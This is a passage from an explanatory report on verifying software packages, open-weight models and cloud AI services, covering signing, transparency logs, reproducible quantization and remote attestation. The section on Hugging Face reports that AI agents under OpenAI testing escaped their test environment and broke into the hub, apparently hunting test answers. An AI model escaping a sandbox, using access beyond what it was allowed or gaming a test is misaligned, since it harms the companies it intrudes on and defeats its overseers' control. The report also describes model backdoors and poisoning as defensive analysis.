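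The project has to watch for certificates and signatures in its own name. Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) describes the company's work on rekor-monitor, a free program that checks Rekor for new entries under a chosen identity and can run as a GitHub workflow. If an alert arrives on a day when nobody made a release, the maintainers know something is wrong. Without the monitor, they would have to wait for someone to notice the malicious package, since an intruder may be able to hide traces in the repository or the build records.

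An attacker who triggers the project's real release workflow produces a log entry with the usual identity. To recognise the entry as false, the maintainers have to compare it with their own list of releases, as DigiNotar's automatic test did with certificates. In December 2025, a small project still had to set up its own monitor. Trail of Bits mentions only as a possible next step a hosted service where maintainers could sign up for alerts through a web form.

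Some projects now have two logs to watch. Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA* announced a cheaper log built from tiles, the static files that newer certificate logs also use. The first version 2 log has been in service since October 2025. Version 2 was supposed to replace the original, but Sigstore has since decided to keep version 1 as the default "for the foreseeable future", because switching would break older software and the move to quantum-resistant signatures will break it again. Package registries and projects can choose version 2, and NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing* describes one project that has. Up-to-date software accepts entries from either log, so a maintainer who monitors only version 1 could miss a false signature in version 2.

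Version 2 also dropped the search index that let people look up entries by identity. Sigstore called the old index a "best-effort service" and plans a replacement whose answers users can verify. Sigstore users would then not need the blind trust that customers place in certificate monitors.

### Adoption by npm and PyPI

The 2022 paper reported more than 2.2 million signatures, including those on Kubernetes, a widely used program for running software across many servers. Package registries then made signing easier for ordinary projects. npm, the main JavaScript registry, introduced Sigstore-based attestations in 2023, according to McCann's *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026). An attestation is a signed statement about a file, in this case where and how it was built. PyPI, the main Python registry, adopted Sigstore in November 2024, and Maven Central, which serves Java, did so in January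 2025, according to Sigstore's *Cosign v3 is now available*. NVIDIA began signing AI models in its catalogue with Sigstore in July 2025.

These dates show when projects could start signing, but not how many do. A registry that supports attestations may still hold many packages without one, so a missing attestation is not suspicious by itself. It is a useful warning if earlier releases of the same package had one.

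### Valid signatures on malicious packages

Attacks on one Python package showed what attestations can and cannot reveal. In December 2024, attackers tampered with the automated build of Ultralytics, a popular library for recognising objects in images. The project's own workflow built and published two releases that contained a cryptocurrency miner. Both had valid attestations, because the right workflow in the right repository had built them. A few days later the attackers used a stolen access token to upload two more malicious releases, bypassing the workflow. Those had no attestations, unlike the project's normal releases.

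A user who required an attestation from the Ultralytics repository would have rejected the second pair and installed the first. PyPI warns that attestations are no substitute for limiting who can trigger a project's publishing workflow. Many projects will find this hard because a workflow that runs automatically may use files or settings that outsiders can influence.

Attackers had got malicious code signed before Sigstore existed. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (Enyedi, 2026) recounts how intruders inserted code into updates for Orion, SolarWinds' network management program. SolarWinds distributed the updates through its normal signed channel, and about 18,000 organisations downloaded them. In the case of xz, a compression tool on which nearly 30,000 Debian and Ubuntu packages depend, the attacker spent a long time gaining the trust of a volunteer project until they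 could add code themselves, then hid a backdoor in it. A signature from the project would have correctly identified someone it had authorised.

A valid signature shows who signed and which bytes they signed. Somebody has to examine or run the code to learn what it does. Socket found the backdoor in boltdb-go with a scanner that reads the contents of packages as users install them. Neither the checksum database nor Sigstore does this.

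McCann objects that a signature doesn't reveal which registry supplied a package. This matters in "dependency confusion", where an attacker publishes a package on a public registry under the same name as a company's private one, with a higher version number. The company's software may then install the public package. A researcher demonstrated the attack in 2021 against Apple, Microsoft, PayPal and more than 30 other organisations. McCann, whose company is developing a rival system, proposes that registries sign everything they distribute. That would identify the source, but a company could also stop the attack with Sigstore by requiring that its private packages be signed with its own identity, since the attacker's package would fail that check. Under either system, the harder task is setting the right rule for every package in advance.

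### Provenance and rebuilding

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a standard for recording provenance. Its build record identifies the service that built a file and lists the instructions, settings and hashes of other packages used. If a project's releases normally come from its main repository, users can reject one that came from an unknown copy. But the build service supplies the information in the record, so an intruder who controls the service may be able to falsify it.

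A reproducible build lets outsiders test that report. Anyone who builds from the same source code gets exactly the same file, so outsiders can build it themselves and compare hashes. The Go Blog points out that this can prove a program contains nothing beyond its source, without anyone having to disassemble it.

Google made Go itself reproducible from version 1.21 and puts the hash of each release in the checksum database. Andrew Ayer, who found Symantec's CrossCert certificates, has run an independent auditor of that database since 2020. It checks for conflicting histories and for versions with more than one hash. In *I'm Independently Verifying Go's Reproducible Builds* (2025), he reports that he extended it to rebuild every release of Go since 1.21, for every type of computer. All 2,672 builds matched, although he first had to remove Google's signatures from the Mac versions, which he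 can't reproduce without Google's key.

Ayer also had to consider whether his own tools contained a backdoor. Go is written in Go, so building it requires an earlier copy, and a backdoor in that copy could insert itself into every new version. He started from an old release written in C and built successive versions up to a recent one, using two different compilers on two operating systems. He got the same bytes each time. To escape this test, a backdoor would have had to be in both compilers and produce identical results, which he considers extremely unlikely.

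Few packages are as easy to rebuild as Go. Willison's *Introducing OSS Rebuild* describes Google's OSS Rebuild project, which works out how to build popular packages from npm, PyPI and the Rust language's registry, then publishes the results as SLSA provenance. The packages' authors don't have to do anything. The project ignores certain differences, such as how a file was compressed, so its results are weaker than an exact match, but it can cover packages whose authors never planned for reproducible builds.

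If outsiders had the source code, rebuilding would expose an attack like the one on SolarWinds, where the intruders changed the product during the build. Rebuilding from the project's official release files would not have exposed the xz backdoor. The attacker had hidden the malicious code in the build scripts and test data, so even an uncompromised computer would have built the same backdoor.

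## Open-weight models: what a signature on the weights proves

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights, the numbers learned in training, anyone can download. Most people get the files from a hub, a website that hosts models from many developers. The best-known hub, Hugging Face, has more than 2 million models, according to Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026). Unlike someone who uses a model over a network, a person who downloads one can hash its files, but it is hard to know what the hash should be.

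A reviewer can read the code of a software package, but a model may consist of many gigabytes of numbers, and nobody can tell by reading them that someone has changed a few thousand. Google calls models an "uninspectable collection of weights". Running the model may not reveal the change either, because an attacker can limit the misbehavior to particular inputs. In an early demonstration in 2023, called PoisonGPT, the French company Mithril Security altered an open model to give a false answer to a question about the first Moon landing, then uploaded it to Hugging Face under a name resembling the original developer's.

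### Signing a model with three files

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, has published a standard way for developers to sign their models. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues) describes a format that works for models of any type and size.

Suppose an invented developer, Northlake, releases a small model as three files. One holds the weights, one holds settings, and one holds the tokenizer, which splits text into the units the model works with. Northlake's signing program hashes each file and writes the names and hashes in a list called a manifest. With made-up, shortened hashes, it looks like this:

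```
config.json          4b1e...
tokenizer.json       a90c...
model.safetensors    77d2...
```

The program signs the manifest and saves both the manifest and the signature in a small fourth file, model.sig. Northlake uploads all four files to a hub.

A user who downloads the model runs a verification program and tells it to expect Northlake's identity. The program checks that Northlake signed the manifest, hashes the three model files, and compares the results with the hashes in the manifest. If an intruder at the hub has changed a single weight, the hash of model.safetensors no longer matches. The intruder could put the new hash in the manifest, but then Northlake's signature would fail. If the intruder signed the new manifest themselves, the program would reject it only because the user had asked for Northlake. A user who copied the expected identity from the model's page on the hub would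 have no protection against an intruder who could edit that page.

Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) demonstrates the check on a model from IBM's Granite family. The tester signs the model, verifies it successfully, and then deletes config.json. The next verification fails with a "signature mismatch" error.

Signing the files as a set also stops people from mixing releases. If Northlake signed each file separately, someone could combine this year's weights with last year's tokenizer, and every signature would be valid. With a single signed manifest, that combination fails verification. A complete copy of last year's release still passes because its own signature is genuine, so users who want the latest version have to find out from another source which release is current.

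The signature covers only the files in the manifest. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (Arif, Lou and Zheng, 2026) shows that someone can alter what users see by changing unprotected templates and settings, without changing the weights.

### Signing without a log

Northlake can sign with a plain key, a certificate it made itself, a certificate from a public or private CA, or Sigstore, described in the previous section. Only Sigstore adds an entry to a public log, and its version of model.sig includes proof of that entry. The other versions contain just a public key or certificates.

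Accepting ordinary keys makes the standard easier to adopt, since many companies already have their own signing systems. But if a Northlake employee used the company's key to sign an altered model for one customer, nobody else might ever learn of the signature. This is why Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, which announced version 1.0 of the signing software in April 2025, recommends logging by default. It says logging helps prevent a "rogue insider" from releasing models in a company's name. The insider could still sign an altered model, but would leave a public entry that the company could find if it monitored the log.

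Public logging doesn't guarantee that every user gets the same model, although Google says it rules out split views, "so any user would get the exact same model". Unlike the Go checksum database, Sigstore doesn't limit a developer to one hash per release. Northlake could sign two different models, log both, and send each to a different customer, and both would pass verification. Someone reading the log would see two entries, but they might look like an ordinary release and its correction. Public logging by itself also doesn't stop the log's operator from showing different versions of the log to different people.

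### Who signs and who checks

A company catalogue such as NVIDIA's is the easiest place to start signing models, because one organisation decides what goes in and can sign all of it. On an open hub, signing depends on the people behind millions of uploads, who have little in common.

When the signing software reached version 1.0, its developers hoped to build it into hubs such as Kaggle and Hugging Face, and into TensorFlow and PyTorch, which many developers use to train models. A hub would check the signature when a model was uploaded and show the result on the model's page, and the training software would sign each model automatically when saving it. At the time, developers and users had to run the signing and checking commands themselves. A year later, Help Net Security reported that many repositories on open hubs still offered limited cryptographic assurance of where a model came from.

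OpenSSF recommends verifying a model when someone uploads it to a hub, when a company puts it into an application, and when a developer uses it to make another model. A user could rely on the hub for the first check, which is convenient but gives no protection if an intruder controls the hub.

Sigstore also suggested that hubs could sign any model that arrived without a signature. A hub's signature would show that the files had not changed since the hub signed them, but not who trained the model or whether someone had altered it before the hub signed it.

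For models with no useful signature, Cisco has released a program that compares the weights of two models and estimates whether one derives from the other. It first compares their architectures, the arrangement of their parts. If that doesn't give a clear answer, it measures patterns in the weights that usually survive further training, such as the relationships between the numbers that represent different words. Such a tool can expose a developer who claims to have trained a model from scratch but modified someone else's. It is poorly suited to finding a small malicious change, because it is designed to recognise two models as related even after one has been altered.

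### The time it takes to hash a model

Every verification involves hashing the whole model. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) reports that this takes up to 26 seconds for GPT2-XL, which has about 1.6 billion weights. If each weight is four bytes, that is roughly a quarter of a gigabyte per second. At the same speed, hashing a model with 70 billion two-byte weights would take more than nine minutes.

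A nine-minute delay matters little if it happens once, after a long download, but it is a bigger problem for a company that loads the same model onto many servers every day. Gan and Ghodsi argue that companies should verify models every time they load them, because an insider can alter a model after the first check. They cite an intern at ByteDance who sabotaged the company's internal models.

Common hash functions such as SHA-256 are slow for this job because each step depends on the result of the one before. The graphics processors (GPUs) that run AI models are fast because they do thousands of calculations at once, so computing such a hash would leave most of a GPU idle. Sentry, the system Gan and Ghodsi built, divides the model into blocks, hashes them at the same time, and combines the hashes in a Merkle tree like those in certificate logs. It can instead combine the hashes by addition,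 which lets the GPU process the blocks in any order. Sentry includes each block's position in its hash, so an attacker can't rearrange the blocks unnoticed.

Sentry authenticated models up to 269 times as fast as a CPU-based system. When a program checks a file on disk and then loads it, someone could swap the file in the short interval between the two steps. Sentry closes that gap by hashing the weights after they reach the GPU's memory.

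Sentry can also record a separate hash for each layer of a model. If a developer claims to have retrained only the last two layers, a user can confirm that the others are unchanged. None of this helps if an attacker controls the computer doing the checking, which Gan and Ghodsi assume is secure.

### The file that people run

Even a careful user may verify one file and run another. Developers usually release and sign weights at full precision, with 16 bits or more per weight. To run a model on a laptop, people often download a quantized copy, which stores the weights at lower precision. A model with 7 billion weights takes up 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 4 gigabytes at 4 bits. Someone other than the developer usually makes the quantized copy, and the developer's signature does not cover it.

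Reproducible builds address a similar problem in ordinary software. More than 96 per cent of the packages in one version of the Debian operating system are reproducible. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) investigated whether outsiders could also rebuild quantized models in GGUF, a file format used by the popular program llama.cpp.

In this format, the quantizing program divides the weights into small blocks. In simplified form, it stores one scale for each block and a short code for each weight, and multiplying the two later gives an approximate weight. For example, with a scale of 0.05, a weight of 0.34 gets the code 7 and comes back as 0.35. The program tries different scales and keeps the one with the smallest error across the block.

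Even without tampering, two computers can produce different scales because they round differently. Some combine a multiplication and an addition into one step and round once, while others round after each. If a computer kept only three digits, it would calculate 1.15 × 1.15 + 0.004 as 1.33 the first way and 1.32 the second. When two scales are almost equally good, such a difference can change which one the program picks, and therefore the file's hash.

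To repeat a conversion exactly, an outsider may therefore need four things:

- the full-precision weights
- the recipe, meaning the precision used for each part of the model
- the calibration file, if the publisher used one, which records how much each weight matters when the model processes sample text
- the version of the quantizing program and how it was compiled, including the rounding setting

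Liu and Tsai examined one file from each of the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026, excluding two that had no weight files. None of the remaining 198 repositories recorded all the information an outsider would need.

GGUF has no field for the compiler, the type of processor or the rounding setting, which helps explain the zero. Liu and Tsai therefore also searched the model cards, the descriptions that publishers write for their models. Nineteen cards gave the version of llama.cpp, but none gave the compiler or the rounding setting. By the more generous of two counts, the full-precision weights and any calibration file were available for 148 of the 198 repositories, so the missing build record was the only obstacle for those. For 44 of the files, the study did not establish that the build settings affect the result.

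### Seven files out of eight

Even when records are missing, an outsider may be able to reproduce a file by guessing the settings and checking whether the result matches. Liu and Tsai tried this on eight files from four repositories by the same publisher, all for models in the Qwen family. Each repository contained a 4-bit and an 8-bit file.

Two settings were missing from the model cards. One was the rounding setting. The other was the detailed recipe, because a card might say only "Q4_K_M", the name of a standard 4-bit recipe, when the publisher had stored some parts of the model at higher precision. Liu and Tsai could read the real recipe from the finished file. The table gives the number of tensors, the separate arrays that hold a model's weights, that they reproduced exactly on x86 processors, the type in most PCs and servers:

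| Model | Tensors | 4-bit file, card only | 4-bit file, settings added | 8-bit file, card only | 8-bit file, settings added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 335 | 260 | 335 | 299 | 335 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 335 | 260 | 335 | 299 | 335 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 441 | 341 | 441 | 393 | 441 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 339 | 170 | 170 | 339 | 339 |

They reproduced one of the eight files with the card alone and seven with both settings. On x86 the default rounding was already correct, so the recipe accounted for the improvement. On arm64 processors, used in recent Apple computers, they also had to change the rounding setting, and reproduced five. The other two 8-bit files each had one tensor whose stored codes differed but represented the same numbers.

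The comparison covered the weights but not the files' headers. The quantizing program writes the calibration file's path on the publisher's computer into the header, so hashes of the whole files would differ even if every weight matched.

The one failure was the 4-bit version of Qwen2.5-7B, made with an older release of llama.cpp whose output also depended on the processor's instruction set. Liu and Tsai tried six combinations of computer, compiler and rounding setting but did not find the one the publisher had used. In an earlier trial with another model made with that release, four honest rebuilds gave three different results, and none matched the published file. An outsider who got such a mismatch could not tell whether the publisher had tampered with the model or used a different computer.

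The calibration file was another obstacle. Liu and Tsai recomputed it from the same model and sample text, but none of its 186 entries matched the published values exactly. The values typically differed by about one part in 18,000, yet using the new file changed 141 of the model's 335 tensors. A publisher therefore has to supply the original calibration file along with its hash.

These results come from two families of models, and a single publisher made all the quantized files in the trial. But the main repair, turning off the combined rounding step, seems to do little harm to the model. When Liu and Tsai tried it, an Apple computer and an x86 machine produced identical files in all four formats they tested. A standard measure of how well the model predicts text changed by 0.06 per cent, too little to distinguish from chance. As of September 2026, llama.cpp had not turned the step off by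 default.

### Why a signature on the quantized file is not enough

If the publisher of a quantized model signs the finished file, a user can confirm who made it, but not that it came from the developer's weights. A dishonest publisher could insert a backdoor during the conversion and still produce a valid signature. Including the developer's signature on the original weights would not help, because the two signatures cover different bytes and neither shows that one file was made from the other.

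Liu and Tsai propose that the publisher sign a manifest of everything that went into the conversion: the hash of the original weights, the recipe, the calibration file, the build settings, and other parts such as the tokenizer. Independent rebuilders would repeat the conversion and record in a transparency log whether they got the same file. Most users would check those results instead of rebuilding the model themselves, and nobody could quietly remove a report of a mismatch. Someone would still have to rebuild the model, and users would have to choose which rebuilders to trust.

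An easier approach would be to accept small differences between the published file and a rebuild. Liu and Tsai tested whether a verifier could tell harmless rounding from tampering. In one model, rounding alone changed about 0.2 per cent of the 4-bit weights, mostly by tiny amounts, and random tampering usually produced larger changes. But a verifier who didn't know how the publisher had built the file had to tolerate so much variation that an attacker could hide about 2 million small random edits among 1.1 billion weights.

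A targeted attack needed far fewer edits. Liu and Tsai made small changes to the numbers that represent a single word, and the model then completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". The attack worked on two of the three prompts they tried, and none of their three statistical tests detected the edits. An exact rebuild would have exposed them, because changing even one weight changes the hash.

Checking a random sample of the file is also a poor way to detect a small attack. Suppose a file has a million blocks and an attacker has changed ten. A verifier who rebuilds 1,000 random blocks has about a 1 per cent chance of finding a changed one. For a 95 per cent chance, the verifier would have to rebuild about 259,000 blocks, more than a quarter of the file.

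### What an exact rebuild can miss

Rebuilding can show that a publisher converted the original weights honestly, but not that those weights were safe. Earlier researchers have shown that an attacker can prepare a full-precision model that behaves normally until someone quantizes it. If the developer signs those weights and an honest publisher converts them, every rebuild will match, but the quantized model will be malicious. Liu and Tsai ran the code for one such attack on a small model and did not get it to work, so they have no measurements of their own. Their method could not detect the attack anyway, because the conversion is correct.

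A publisher could also choose a harmful calibration file. The manifest would identify the file, and every rebuilder would use it and get the same harmful result, so somebody would have to examine the file itself to find the problem.

Signing at the source has the same limit. Google says signing a model during training and verifying it at every later step would prevent most of the tampering it describes, provided nobody has compromised the training system. If someone poisons the training data or alters the model before the developer signs it, the signature protects the altered model.

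### Were Hugging Face's models altered?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, as OpenAI later described in a technical report. Users needed to know whether anyone had changed the models they were downloading. Model signing is meant to guard against this kind of hub compromise.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces (applications that users host on the site). It also said the company had verified that its own software packages and container images were clean. Hugging Face published a longer account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. According to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a summary by the Italian technology company noze, the agents had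 gained permission to change some of Hugging Face's source code. Hugging Face found no unauthorised changes to that code, and its published packages matched their expected hashes. It also listed customers' models as unaffected.

A match with a known hash is strong evidence that a package is unchanged, as long as the intruder could not also alter the hash. A finding of "no evidence of tampering" depends on how complete the investigators' records were. The agents had administrator rights over several of Hugging Face's internal clusters, and DigiNotar's investigators could not rely on logs from machines where the intruder had such rights. Hugging Face was in a better position because it could reconstruct about 17,600 actions from the agents' own logs, kept on a sandbox they had used, according to its account quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*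 (2026). It also believed that the agents were looking for the answers to a test, which would have given them little reason to alter anyone's model. But the 17,600 actions are only those that Hugging Face could recover.

There was little outside confirmation. Hugging Face said that forensic specialists had supported its work, but *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, a commentator's review of the evidence, had identified no public findings from outside investigators by 16 August. It stresses that finding no unauthorised software release does not mean the agents lacked the access to make one. OpenAI (2026) had also engaged two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, but their task was to assess how its models had behaved.

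If the developer had signed a model before the attack began on 9 July, users could check it without waiting for these reports. Verifying the signature against an identity learned outside Hugging Face would show whether the files had changed, whatever the intruders had done to the hub. Without a signature, users could hash the files and compare them with a copy downloaded before that date, or with hashes the developer had published elsewhere. A matching hash on the hub would be weaker evidence, because an intruder who could replace a model might also have been able to replace its hash.

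Hugging Face advised users to replace their access tokens and review recent activity on their accounts. Developers who did this also protected the people who used their models, because a thief with a token that allowed uploads could have replaced a model without breaking into the hub again. The thief could not have signed the replacement in the developer's name if the developer signed models through a separate account.

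People running quantized copies had fewer options. The original developer's signature did not cover their files, and few of them could have repeated the conversion from what the copy's publisher had recorded. If that publisher had not signed the copy, they had to find an older download or a hash from outside the hub to compare it with.

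## AI services in data centres: Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Most people use AI models without downloading them. They type into an app, or their software sends text to a provider's API (an interface that lets one program use another's service), and a computer in a data centre returns an answer. The provider says which model it used, but users have no file to hash, so they have to trust the provider.

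A dishonest provider can save money by charging for one model while running a smaller one or a quantized copy of the original. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) notes that a provider may also switch models for an innocent reason, such as heavy demand. The risk is greater with resellers, which pass customers' requests on to other companies' models. *KBF* (2026) cites research that found deceptive claims about models among unofficial resellers.

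### Testing for a swapped model

Cai and colleagues tested several ways to catch a provider that swaps models and tries to hide it. The simplest is to ask the model what it is. They asked four models and quantized copies of them, 500 times each. The models usually knew their family and developer, but gave reliable answers about their size or precision less than 5 per cent of the time. When a hidden instruction told three models from other companies to say they were Meta's Llama, they generally did.

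Another method is to train a program to recognise a model's writing style. Earlier researchers had told different models apart with about 98 per cent accuracy, and larger from smaller models of the same series with about 80 per cent. When Cai and colleagues tried to distinguish models from their quantized copies, accuracy was between 48 and 52 per cent, no better than chance. Standard exams also did little to distinguish them. The original Llama 3 70B scored 78.2 per cent on a test of general knowledge and its quantized copy scored 77.8, while the copy did better on a set of hard science questions.

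A statistical test that compares many answers to the same 25 prompts had some success in detecting a quantized copy of a large model when the copy wrote every answer. When the copy wrote only a fifth of them, the test flagged the provider about 5 per cent of the time, which is as often as it would flag an honest one. A provider could also recognise well-known exam questions and send only those to the real model.

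Some APIs report the probability that the model gave to each word it chose. These probabilities are an outside auditor's best evidence of which model is running, but the auditor needs a copy of the real model for comparison, and four of the eleven providers that Cai and colleagues studied did not report them. Even honest providers produce slightly different probabilities because their hardware and software differ. Cai and colleagues also compared answers from various APIs with answers they generated themselves, with random choice turned off, and found no exact matches in 100 attempts.

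Researchers have since built better tests. *KBF* uses the limits of a model's knowledge as a fingerprint to compare a reseller's service with the developer's own. Across 16 services, it detected all 155 substitutions that would have been profitable for a dishonest reseller, and flagged none of the 16 honest services. But 16 is a small sample, and a test that wrongly flagged one honest service in ten would still have nearly a one-in-five chance of flagging none of the 16.

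A partial swap takes longer to find. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) estimates the number of queries an auditor needs:

```
m = ln(1/δ) / (ε × q)
```

Here ε is the share of requests that the provider diverts, q is the share of the substitute's answers that look wrong, and δ is the auditor's acceptable chance of missing the swap. With a 4-bit copy of a small Qwen model, the best prompt gave q = 0.42, while a less suitable one gave 0.06, barely above the false alarm rate of 0.05. At q = 0.42 and δ = 0.05, m is about 72 if the provider diverts a tenth of requests and over 700 if it diverts one in a hundred. These figures are for catching one revealing answer, and an auditor would need more before accusing anyone, because the genuine model's answers sometimes look wrong too.

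Honest providers also cause false alarms when they change settings such as the randomness of answers or the default instructions. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, relies on the observation that such changes mostly affect all the answers together, while swapping the model for only some requests leaves a few odd answers among many normal ones. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) tests 16 models from 10 families and also estimates what share of requests a reseller has diverted.

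All these tests need a trustworthy reference. An auditor can run the weights of an open-weight model, but for a closed model the only reference is the developer's own service. The auditor can use that service to catch a cheating reseller, but not a developer who quietly replaces the model, because the reference changes too.

### Grok's published instructions

Users also can't see the system prompt, the standing instructions that a provider gives a model before the user's first message. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts on X. xAI said that somebody had changed Grok's system prompt without authorisation. The company then began publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub, where anyone can read them and see later edits.

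People can criticise the prompt that xAI publishes on GitHub, but they can't confirm that the live service uses it. If an employee made another unauthorised change to the live prompt without changing the GitHub copy, readers would see nothing unusual. They could ask Grok to recite its prompt, but a model can misquote its instructions or follow an order to keep them secret. To verify that the service uses the published prompt, outsiders need evidence from the computer that runs the service.

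### How an iPhone chooses a server

Apple's Private Cloud Compute provides that kind of evidence about a server's software. Apple announced it in 2024 for requests that need a larger model than an iPhone, iPad or Mac can run. The server has to read a request to answer it, so Apple could not use the end-to-end encryption that keeps it from seeing the text of iMessages.

Apple instead uses remote attestation, in which a computer's hardware signs a statement about the software the computer is running. Each server has a Secure Enclave, a separate security processor that holds private keys which, according to Apple, cannot be copied. The statement contains "measurements", which are hashes of the server's software.

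Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the company's first technical account of the system, describes how the parts fit together. Suppose someone asks their iPhone to do something that needs the larger model:

1. Apple has already put the measurements of its current server software in a public transparency log.
2. The phone contacts Apple through a relay run by another company, which hides the phone's network address. Apple's load balancer, the machine that shares out the work, offers a small group of servers.
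3. The phone checks each server's certificate, which Apple issued after inspecting the hardware, and compares the server's signed measurements with the releases in the log.
4. It encrypts the request so that only the servers that passed can read it.
5. One of those servers answers the request and deletes the data.

Step 3 resembles Chrome's rejection of certificates without SCTs. If an intruder installed altered software on a server, the server's measurements would not match any release in the log, so phones would not send it anything.

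The intruder might physically tamper with one server instead of changing the software. Apple tries to prevent such an attacker from targeting a particular user. The phone withholds the user's identity from the load balancer and proves its right to use the service with a single-use credential that Apple can't link to a person. Because the phone encrypts each request for only a few servers, one compromised server could read only a small portion of the traffic.

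### Trying to slip in a spying release

If an Apple employee, or a government with power over Apple, wanted the servers to save people's requests, Apple would have to log the new software, because phones reject software that isn't in the log. The entry would be permanent, and Apple has promised to publish the software itself within 90 days, or sooner if the relevant update comes out first. Researchers could then find the code that saves requests. If Apple withheld the software, they would see a log entry with no published software to match it.

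So phones may trust a release for up to 90 days before anyone outside Apple can inspect it. Like an SCT, the log entry is a promise that evidence will follow. It commits Apple to particular bytes, but if the release copied users' requests to spy on them, those users would find out too late.

An Apple employee might try to read users' requests with an administrator's tools on a server running approved software. Apple says it left out remote login, debugging tools and general-purpose logging so that its staff can't read a request, even during an emergency. Researchers can look for these features in the published software, which gives them more evidence than an ordinary privacy policy would.

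The phone also has to trust Apple's hardware. Apple photographs the components of each server in high resolution before sealing it, fits a switch that detects if the server is opened, and checks the machine again when it reaches the data centre, while an outside observer watches. But the phone receives only the certificate issued at the end of this process. If Apple certified a key from a machine without these protections, the phone would accept it, just as a browser accepts a false certificate from a trusted CA.

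Apple (2026) has published an outside auditor's report, covering May 2025 to April 2026, on the system that prepares servers for use. Apple commissioned the audit, as CAs commission theirs. The report concerns Apple's controls over that process, so users can't learn from it whether the server software is safe or the model is good.

Apple also runs the log, so it could in principle show a split view. Researchers can use Apple's tools to check the log's consistency. Requests are also anonymous, so Apple would find it hard to single out the person it wanted to deceive.

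### Who has read the software?

Attestation does not test whether a model behaves well. If Apple released a model that gave bad medical advice or was trained to favour Apple's products, every measurement could still match the log. Apple protects model files from alteration in the same way as code, but this only keeps the model as Apple released it.

A server's behaviour may also depend on more than the release. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' documents, recorded the contents list of Apple's security guide after a July 2026 update. The list includes settings that Apple can change while a server is running and files that it distributes to servers separately. An outsider would have to examine these as well to predict how a server would behave.

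According to Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, researchers can download each release and run it on a Mac with at least 16 gigabytes of memory. They can modify the software and send requests to demonstration models. Apple publishes all the programs in compiled form, but the source code for only some security-critical parts. Working out what a program does without its source code is possible but takes much longer. In June 2024, before the tools were available, Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) repeated the cryptographer Matthew Green's concern that it was unclear which machine-learning code Apple would release.

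Apple pays people to look. AppleInsider reports rewards of up to $1 million for the most serious flaws. In July 2026, Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) described a flaw that had earned one of the company's researchers $150,000. (The company is not the model-hashing system of the same name in the previous section.)

At least one capable outsider has therefore examined the software closely enough to find a serious problem. The discovery also shows that a server can run exactly the software listed in the log and still have a security hole. Outsiders cannot know how many people have looked and found nothing, or which parts they skipped.

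### Apple's software on Google's machines

On 8 June 2026 Apple announced that it would also run Private Cloud Compute in Google's data centres for its most demanding models, which use technology from Google's Gemini. These servers have Nvidia GPUs, Intel processors and Google's Titan security chip. Apple had built its guarantees on its own hardware and now had to extend them to machines that another company owns.

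The Intel and Nvidia parts provide "confidential computing", in which the processor encrypts a program's memory so that the owner of the machine can't read it. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says the company also logs the software running beneath the program, which ordinary confidential computing treats as untrusted, and will publish all the programs, as it does for its own servers. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) adds that Google and Apple built this software as open source so that outsiders can inspect it.

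Apple keeps a second append-only record that lists the hardware. InfoQ (2026) interprets this as a sign that Apple deeply distrusts the machines it rents. For parts that could leak users' data, Apple requires attestation from the chips of at least two independent vendors, so someone who stole one vendor's key could not forge the whole attestation.

The service did not have all these protections when it started. MacRumors' *Apple's Private AI Will Run on Google's Servers* (2026) reported that Apple would add them gradually during testing. Apple planned to finish adding them over the summer and to give researchers access to live servers in a special research mode.

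### WhatsApp and Google

Meta and Google have built similar services. WhatsApp's Private Processing lets Meta's models summarise a user's messages, which WhatsApp otherwise encrypts end to end. Google's Private AI Compute runs Gemini models for requests from phones and other devices.

| | Apple | WhatsApp | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the log | Apple | Cloudflare | Google |
| What it publishes | Measurements and program files of every release, some source code, research tools | Log entries for server images and hashes of prompts, a design paper | Hashes of software, a technical brief |
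| Who has examined it | Researchers seeking rewards, and an auditor for the preparation of servers | NCC Group and Trail of Bits | NCC Group |

WhatsApp's arrangement has an advantage over Apple's because Meta can't rewrite a log that Cloudflare keeps. Cloudflare, like the operator of a certificate log, does not have to judge the entries, though. According to NCC Group (2025), a security company that Meta hired, the log also covers the prompts given to the model. If xAI had used such a log and Grok's servers had refused unlogged prompts, the unauthorised change would have left a permanent entry. A hash alone would not have revealed the new wording, but xAI could have seen that somebody had added a prompt it did not recognise.

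A second review, Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025), found 28 issues, 8 of them serious. One serious problem was that phones could not be sure an attestation was recent, so a server might have presented an old statement that no longer described its software. Three other findings concerned the log and the software behind it:

- outsiders could not rebuild the server images and compare hashes
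- the system did not enforce the separation between different kinds of log entry
- log entries never expired

The missing expiry date matters because an intruder can bring back an old release with a publicly known flaw if phones still accept that release's entry. CyberInsider (2026) reports that Meta addressed all 28 issues before releasing the feature. The review became public on 7 April 2026, about eight months after its date.

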